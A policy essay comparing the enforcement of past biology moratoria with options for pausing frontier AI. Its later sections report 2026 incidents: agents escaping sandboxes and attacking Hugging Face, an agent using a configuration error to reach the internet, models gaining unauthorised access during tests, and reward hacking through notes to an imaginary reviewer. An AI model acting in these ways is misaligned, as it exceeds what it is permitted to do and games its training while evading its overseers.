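# What gave past research and technology moratoria their force, and what could do the same for frontier AI

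## What a moratorium needs in order to hold

A moratorium is a temporary stop on a whole class of activity. The people who do the work may agree to it among themselves, as molecular biologists did in 1974 for certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms, or an authority may order it. Either way, the stop lasts only as long as something makes people keep to it. Biologists in the 1970s depended on federal grants, largely from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on the colleagues who judged their grant applications and papers. An electricity company could not lawfully run a nuclear reactor without a federal licence. By contrast, a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, trains its models with money from customers and investors, in data centres that it owns or rents, and in the United States it needs no federal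 permit to begin.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a "Halt", a worldwide stop on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have good grounds to think they can resume safely, which might take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. They distinguish the Halt from the "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional machinery that would let governments impose one. The distinction is useful even to readers who reject their forecast, because a decision to stop does little without the means to enforce it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Whether a pause is desirable involves arguments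 about authoritarian rivals and lost benefits, but whether it is feasible depends partly on enforcement, which can be checked.

### Levers, licences and compute

A lever is whatever makes people comply with a moratorium: reputation, money, permission or punishment. The legal forms it can take fail in different ways. A funding condition binds only those who take the government's money, so a laboratory can escape it by using private money. A licence is a regulator's permission for an activity that is unlawful without it. An export control is a US rule, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, that requires a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. A company that buys its chips and trains its models in the United States ordinarily exports nothing, so it would not need such a licence.

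Compute means computing power, which engineers count for training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model before anyone outside the company uses it. The machines work through an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of a run is

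C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the data. Take a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, and the run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 100,000 chips each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they finish in three million seconds, or about 35 days. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show what an enforcer is up against. Half as many chips would take twice as long, so a shortage of chips may delay a run without preventing it.

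### Stopping a run and stopping a release

Release means making a trained model available to people outside the company. Outsiders can see it happen, because the company announces a product and customers log in, and an inspector can test the model that a rule covers. A training run happens inside a building, so outsiders learn about it mostly from the company. For example, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which the company disclosed in the prospectus for its sale of shares.

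A training run produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable machines can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing compared with making it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American AI companies. This is unproven, but a ban on releasing models would not prevent such theft. A company that stops a run halfway also still has the intermediate versions it saved along the way, and it can often use them or resume training from them.

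The company can also use an unreleased model internally. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Code is a poor measure of research, and a company selling shares has an incentive to report a high figure. Still, a model that a regulator had barred from sale could do the same work, including work on its own successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to build the business around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Models can also cause harm before release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, noted Anthropic's disclosure that its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

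There is still a case for restricting release rather than training. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a rule against training has to rely on a proxy such as the amount of compute, which will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A rule against release can rely on tests of the finished model. Blocking release also keeps competitors from learning from a model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks those customers probably included other AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's responses.

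Financially, though, a stop on training is easier for a company to bear than a block on release, at least until a rival brings out something better. A company that postpones a training run can keep selling its older models and use the idle machines to serve customers. If a release is blocked, the company has already paid for the training run and has a model it can use but not sell.

Amodei's outline for legislation, which he published on 30 November 2026, treats these as separate points of control. According to Common Dreams' summary, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and the government could block a model that independent testers judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. That wait would restrict internal use, which a moratorium covering only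 training and release could miss.

### Six tests for a lever

The following questions make up a working checklist, not a legal standard.

- *Reach*: does the lever bind this actor? A condition on NIH grants binds a university laboratory that takes them and does not touch a company that lives on sales and investment.
- *Visibility*: can the enforcer see the activity in time? If developers had to report their runs once a quarter, the 35-day run worked out above could start and finish between two reports.
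- *Default*: is the activity unlawful until someone allows it? A reactor licence works that way, and so would the permit for "advanced" AI work in the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes.
- *Penalty*: does the punishment outweigh the gain? Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, the figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), would cover a fine of $1 billion in less than six days.
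- *Ways around*: can the actor turn to other money, suppliers or countries? Anthropic has large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, AMD, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom, by Mint's list, so a refusal by one of them would leave seven.
- *Staying power*: who can lift the moratorium or strike it down? Any of the six technology executives who signed an AI accord with President Trump in September 2026 can walk away from it, because, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* points out, the accord is voluntary.

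A weak answer to one question can undo good answers to the others. The Ban Superintelligence Act would provide good visibility, since a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have complete access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure. Its penalties are also heavy, with up to 20 years in prison for the worst offenders and ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry. But the department's secretary would also decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. A secretary who disliked the law could presumably set the threshold so high that hardly anyone needed a permit.

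It is also only a bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on that count, some 31 House Republicans. This difficulty would help a moratorium that did become law, since its opponents would have to get a repeal through the same Congress. An agency rule or a presidential order is easier to make but also easier for a later administration to withdraw.

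### Who pays for frontier AI

The largest sums come from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres for themselves and for others. Together they spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion over the full year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. This money also pays for machines that serve customers and for other fixed assets, so the figures don't measure spending on training. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) attributes $750 billion to AI in 2026, slightly more than the four companies' entire capital budgets on Fitzgerald's count, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

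Cash from these companies' ordinary business now barely covers the build-out. In the first nine months of 2026 their operations brought in $498 billion and they invested $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times.

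The developers that rent much of this capacity differ a good deal in how much they need outside money. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) put the offering at $81.3 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that about $79.4 billion of that went to the company. OpenAI depends more on outside money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gave its third-quarter operating loss as $10.9 billion, citing a report with an unnamed source. The first part of OpenAI's current funding round, $11 billion, would cover about one more quarter of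 losses at that rate.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its numbers need more care. Its audited results for 2025 were leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as reported, not filed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes the company's sales rate in the autumn of 2026 as flat for two months. An annualised rate projects recent sales over twelve months and is not money received. The two developers have also calculated revenue differently, so their figures in the rows below are not exactly comparable.

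| Company | Amount | Period | Standing of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Over $210 billion capital spending | Third quarter 2026 | Quarterly results, unaudited | Fitzgerald |
| The same four | $720–740 billion capital spending | Full year 2026 | Company forecasts | Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion revenue | 2025 | Annual accounts in the prospectus, which US rules require a company to have audited | Financial Express |
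| Anthropic | $33.2 billion revenue | January–September 2026 | Interim figure; treat as unaudited | Moran |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion revenue | 2025 | Audited but leaked | Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI | $10 billion revenue | Third quarter 2026 | Unnamed source, unaudited | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion annualised revenue | End of November 2026 | Press report, unaudited | EconoTimes |

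Nobody plays the role in frontier AI that the NIH played in biology. Investors can withhold money, but there are many of them and they want a return. On 29 October they cut Alphabet's market value by nearly $500 billion because they worried about whether its spending would pay off, not about whether its models were safe. The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November have even less say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects the majority of the board.

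Private money does not make a developer independent, though. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing power. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, a six-month pause would cost Anthropic about $18.6 billion for this supplier alone, unless the contracts let it suspend payment or it could use the capacity to serve paying customers.

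## Voluntary restraint by scientists

Biologists have twice stopped a line of experiments worldwide without a law requiring it, in 1974 and again in 2012. As far as anyone has shown, the researchers who could have done the work complied both times. In 2018 a Chinese scientist ignored a similar consensus against making babies from gene-edited embryos. Colleagues' disapproval requires no legislation and takes almost no effort to organize. A pause that AI companies agreed among themselves would depend on something similar, so it matters why disapproval was enough in 1974 and 2012 but not in 2018.

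### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

The research at issue in 1974 involved recombinant DNA, or spliced DNA. To make it, researchers use proteins called restriction enzymes to cut one organism's DNA at particular sequences. They often insert the piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome and can pass to one another. The bacteria then copy the foreign piece as they multiply. Some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread because the standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

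Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to hold back. In 1971 his laboratory was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the project. Donald Fredrickson ran the NIH during the later dispute over this research, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

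At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg. He met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974, and they decided to ask all researchers to stop certain experiments. Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness later signed the request too. All four were doing the experiments that had caused the alarm, so the signatories included some of the people best placed to break the moratorium.

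In a letter to *Science* on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- *Type 1*: building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, which those strains did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
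- *Type 2*: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to any other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not to stop, a wider group of experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975, but they set no penalties and named no one to check compliance. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

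Most of the evidence about compliance comes from people who took part. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium despite widespread consternation. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase and may be following him. The signatories assigned nobody to check compliance, so an unpublished breach could have gone unnoticed.

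There is better evidence about individuals. A month after the letter came out, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent its signatories a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to other biologists. He had reservations about the request's scope, but he pledged to drop Type 1 experiments already under way and to start none of Type 2. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained in *Nature*, partly because the journal's version of the letter omitted a word and so seemed to ban research he had done for years. But Lord Ashby, who chaired the working party considering how Britain should respond, told Berg in November that its members agreed the pause had been valuable (Ashby 1974).

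About 150 molecular biologists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the moratorium to end. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a vote on a statement that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority voted in favour. The participants then approved a provisional statement under which most experiments could resume with suitable containment but some could not. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it.

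The pause lasted a little over seven months. The day after it ended, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

### Where the pressure came from

The field was small, and its members depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory had isolated EcoRI, the restriction enzyme that made splicing easy, and the plasmid he and Cohen had used was Cohen's. Anyone who wanted a plasmid had to ask for it, and the request often revealed what they planned to do with it. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some requests came from scientists who wanted to insert tumour-virus DNA, the kind of experiment Berg had already given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Other laboratories had EcoRI by then, so refusing to supply it would probably only have slowed a determined researcher.

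Journals mattered because scientists have to publish their evidence to get credit for a discovery. Fredrickson describes recognition for making a discovery first as the main personal reward. Someone who broke the moratorium could either hide the result and get no credit, or publish it and reveal the breach to future reviewers. This could deter scientists with little need for editors to announce a ban.

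Fear of legislation had more effect at Asilomar than on the original letter. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, said he worried that one group's recommendations would become law. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson thought that this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. Their fears were reasonable, since federal, state and local legislators proposed various controls over the following years, though the National Library of Medicine says that none became law.

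Funding was another source of pressure. Berg and his co-signers had addressed one of their requests to the director of the NIH, the field's main funder, which took months to respond. The government created the advisory committee on 7 October 1974, and on 19 December the NIH's acting director, Ronald Lamont-Havers, wrote to Berg that the agency had endorsed the moratorium (NIH, 1974). The NIH had begun taking steps to make its own scientists and contractors comply and to have grant holders "cautioned similarly". A caution is well short of a threat to cancel a grant, but researchers who expected to apply for another grant would presumably have heeded it.

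### The 2012 pause on H5N1 experiments

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, though it did not spread from person to person. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model human flu. In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported. The expert board behind this request had no legal power over the journals or the laboratories.

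On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They pledged to do no research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*).

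The pause lasted just over a year. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended that it continue until the authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. By October three of them, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists whose governments had approved the work should resume it, and that waiting for every country to decide was unreasonable. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quoted critics of the decision but reported no breach of the moratorium.

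The pause looks like a success for voluntary restraint. It continued for seven months after *Nature* had published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* had published Fouchier's in June, which suggests that the researchers had not paused only to get their papers published. But the conditions for a promise were unusually good, because the people who made it were the main people able to do the experiments, and only a few countries had laboratories doing them.

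Funding also affected who could go back to work. An NIH institute had paid for Fouchier's and Kawaoka's original H5N1 experiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Once the scientists had lifted their own moratorium, only the funder's remained. Fouchier told reporters that the part of his research without NIH money would restart within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for US agencies to finish their rules before resuming any of his.

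### The gene-edited babies of 2018

By 2015 biologists could edit human embryos with CRISPR, a cheap and widely available tool for cutting DNA at a chosen sequence. Such edits can pass to the person's descendants. In December of that year the organisers of an international summit in Washington, led by David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, declared that any clinical use of such editing would be irresponsible for the time being. They wanted researchers to establish first that it was safe and effective, and society to broadly agree that the particular use was appropriate. They did not use the word "moratorium". In a 2017 report, the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, which made it a little less clear what was ruled out.

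He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to help fathers with HIV have uninfected children. In January 2019 the state news agency Xinhua reported provincial investigators' preliminary findings that he had raised the money himself, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. Other people had taken blood tests in place of the volunteers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

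Almost none of the pressures that upheld the 1974 moratorium applied to He Jiankui. He didn't depend on a grant committee for the project, and he could get the tools without asking a rival who might object. Some colleagues did know about the work. The Associated Press reported that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned in April 2018 of a pregnancy, disapproved in private and did not make it public. He Jiankui also meant to publish, but the children would have been born by then, so publication could expose the breach but not prevent it.

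Scientists condemned the experiment within days, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave the collaborators lighter sentences. The punishment therefore came from a criminal law that did not depend on the summit's declaration.

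### How much the norms did alone

Berg makes the best case for norms. He argues that the 1974 moratorium and Asilomar succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, even though they had good reason to want to be left alone. This earned them public trust, and they agreed on rules before a permanent opposition could form. The participants also wanted the research to go ahead, so they had a reason to compromise instead of leaving outsiders to write the rules.

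The dates partly support him. Berg gave up his own experiment in 1971, when he had only his colleagues' objections to consider, and Curtiss made his pledge about four months before the NIH wrote that it was cautioning grant holders. The moratorium also reached scientists in countries where the NIH funded little of the work.

The case against crediting scientists' voluntary restraint is that they had to give up little. The moratorium covered two types of experiment, and biologists could continue neighbouring work. They also knew from the start that a meeting early in 1975 would reconsider it. The NIH endorsed the moratorium before that meeting, was the meeting's main sponsor, and turned the outcome into rules for its grant holders within a day. The limits agreed at the meeting, held at Asilomar, lasted much longer, with no substantial relaxation until the end of 1978, but researchers who ignored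 those limits risked losing federal money. The seven months of restraint before Asilomar are therefore little guide to whether colleagues' opinion could have kept limits in place for four years.

In the same field, pressure from a powerful colleague once worked against caution. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share samples of a hybrid virus unless the recipients acknowledged its possible hazards and took precautions. Watson, by then the director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand over the samples, and Lewis supplied the laboratory the following month. The NIH later required outside recipients of such viruses to sign an agreement, but Fredrickson records that a number of the researchers who signed did not keep to it.

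Norms probably started the 1974 moratorium and sustained it for the first few months. It is much less certain that they could have sustained it for years without the NIH as funder, and the NIH got involved too early for anyone to test this. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the method would work on newer disputes, which he described as often "beset with economic self-interest" and increasingly with irreconcilable ethical and religious conflicts. In 2019, after gene-edited babies were born in China, he joined 17 other scientists in calling for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, and this time they asked governments to commit themselves to it.

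### The six tests applied to peer pressure

Peer pressure restrains people who need something from their peers. In 1974 that described nearly everyone who could splice DNA. The participants at Asilomar came overwhelmingly from universities, hospitals and research institutes, with only a handful from companies such as General Electric and G.D. Searle. Frontier AI also has few developers, which helps, but their funding doesn't depend on their peers. A developer's researchers may care a good deal about what colleagues elsewhere think of them, but that would restrain the company only if enough of them refused to do the work or left.

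*Visibility.* Biologists learned of one another's plans through requests for materials, conferences and gossip, and of finished experiments through journals. Someone who broke a moratorium and carefully hid it would not have been caught in time. An AI company can profit from a model while keeping the training run private, so it lacks a scientist's incentive to reveal its methods.

*Default.* A biologist who ignored the letter needed nobody's permission to go ahead. The burden was on everyone else to notice and object.

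Scientists who defy a moratorium can lose papers, grants and invitations if their peers disapprove, and together these losses may end a career. Nobody spelled out these penalties when scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 or H5N1 transmission research in 2012, and they deter someone much less if that person expects fame or a fortune from going first.

In Shenzhen, private money and secrecy were enough to get around voluntary restraint. Fouchier needed neither, because he had funding from outside the NIH and could openly restart part of his research while Kawaoka waited.

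The researchers who had stopped also decided when to start again. At Asilomar, Science for the People, a watchdog group that included molecular biologists, asked in a letter for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it, and the next day they voted to resume the research.

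## Voluntary pauses by AI companies

From July to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work on new models. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which a company's models broke into computer systems or reached the internet without permission. Unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974, each pause covered a single company, which decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

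### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

After pretraining, the main phase of a training run, developers train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as fixing software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If cheating earns a high score, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Many tasks involve running code, so developers confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

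In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, OpenAI models acting without step-by-step human direction, escaped their sandbox during a hacking test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked the jobs one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*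 (2026), but the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It delayed the release, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

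Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's own pauses. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during outside testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported another. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the tasks and scoring rules a model trains on. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring software.

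None of this stopped either company's business. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI was about to release Astra. It concludes that neither company was "fully pausing", at least by the standard of the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a far broader and longer pause.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The pause ended when training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. They found weaknesses in almost every service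 that still had an outside connection, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported, and the company now trains its frontier models without internet access.

The September incident counts against the August pause. OpenAI restarted its largest run after meeting its own new security requirements, and an agent still escaped 23 days later. The breach was small and OpenAI caught it, but the company had been free to restart without anyone outside it agreeing that the earlier repairs were sufficient.

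OpenAI has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of taking more time to meet safety standards. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned an October release but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic then slowed down without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused general release of new frontier models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for legislation, though he said it could grow.

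### Why they stopped

Most of what outsiders know about why the companies paused comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI said it wanted time to bring its monitoring and security up to the level its models required, and that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, so OpenAI made a real sacrifice, though only it can say how large.

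OpenAI apparently would not have broken any rule against training if it had carried on in August. The likely consequence was another break-in, which could have brought lawsuits, frightened customers and given politicians a reason to act. Those risks give a company a strong incentive to fix its sandbox, but a weaker one to stay paused once the sandbox looks secure.

A company can also pause for ordinary engineering reasons, as Anthropic did twice earlier in the year, before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model had started writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged faults in over 10% of those in use. A model that cheats is a worse product as well as a more dangerous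 one, so Anthropic had reason to fix it even without outside pressure.

A harder case would be a model that does what customers want and endangers mainly other people. The 2026 pauses provide little evidence of how companies would handle such a model. Anthropic's November delay comes closest because no accident forced it, but it lasted six weeks, and a moratorium might need to last much longer.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means a company taking enough time, voluntarily or under compulsion, to meet a reasonable safety standard, and need not involve a fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that outsiders have no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time under market pressure to move.

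### Safety policies as promises

A written policy could in principle supply some of that assurance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

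Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others pressed ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. It had also always reserved the right to revise the policy if its rivals made no similar commitments. It replaced the old pledge with more disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic said that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but it described them as "no hard commitments".

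The argument about rivals is reasonable up to a point, since a company that stops alone may lose customers and influence without making the world much safer. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind and the company is most tempted to continue, and Anthropic's promise no longer covers that situation. The episode also shows how easily a company can change a promise it made to itself. Defenders can answer that an honest statement of what Anthropic will do is better than a pledge it would have broken under pressure.

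Anthropic paused more after it weakened the pledge than the change would suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this strategy also involves racing towards superintelligence, and he considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate.

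In September, by contrast, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear engineers have to make. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. For now, its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review its decisions.

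### Attempts to slow down together

The best-known call for a joint pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Thousands of people signed, but the leading developers did not pause and governments did not require them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

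By July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading laboratories, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In it they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The wording is evidence that people inside the companies did not expect one company to hold back for long by itself.

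Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed three steps, and said that companies need not complete one before starting the next:

- Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it.
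- The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's, with some means of verifying it.

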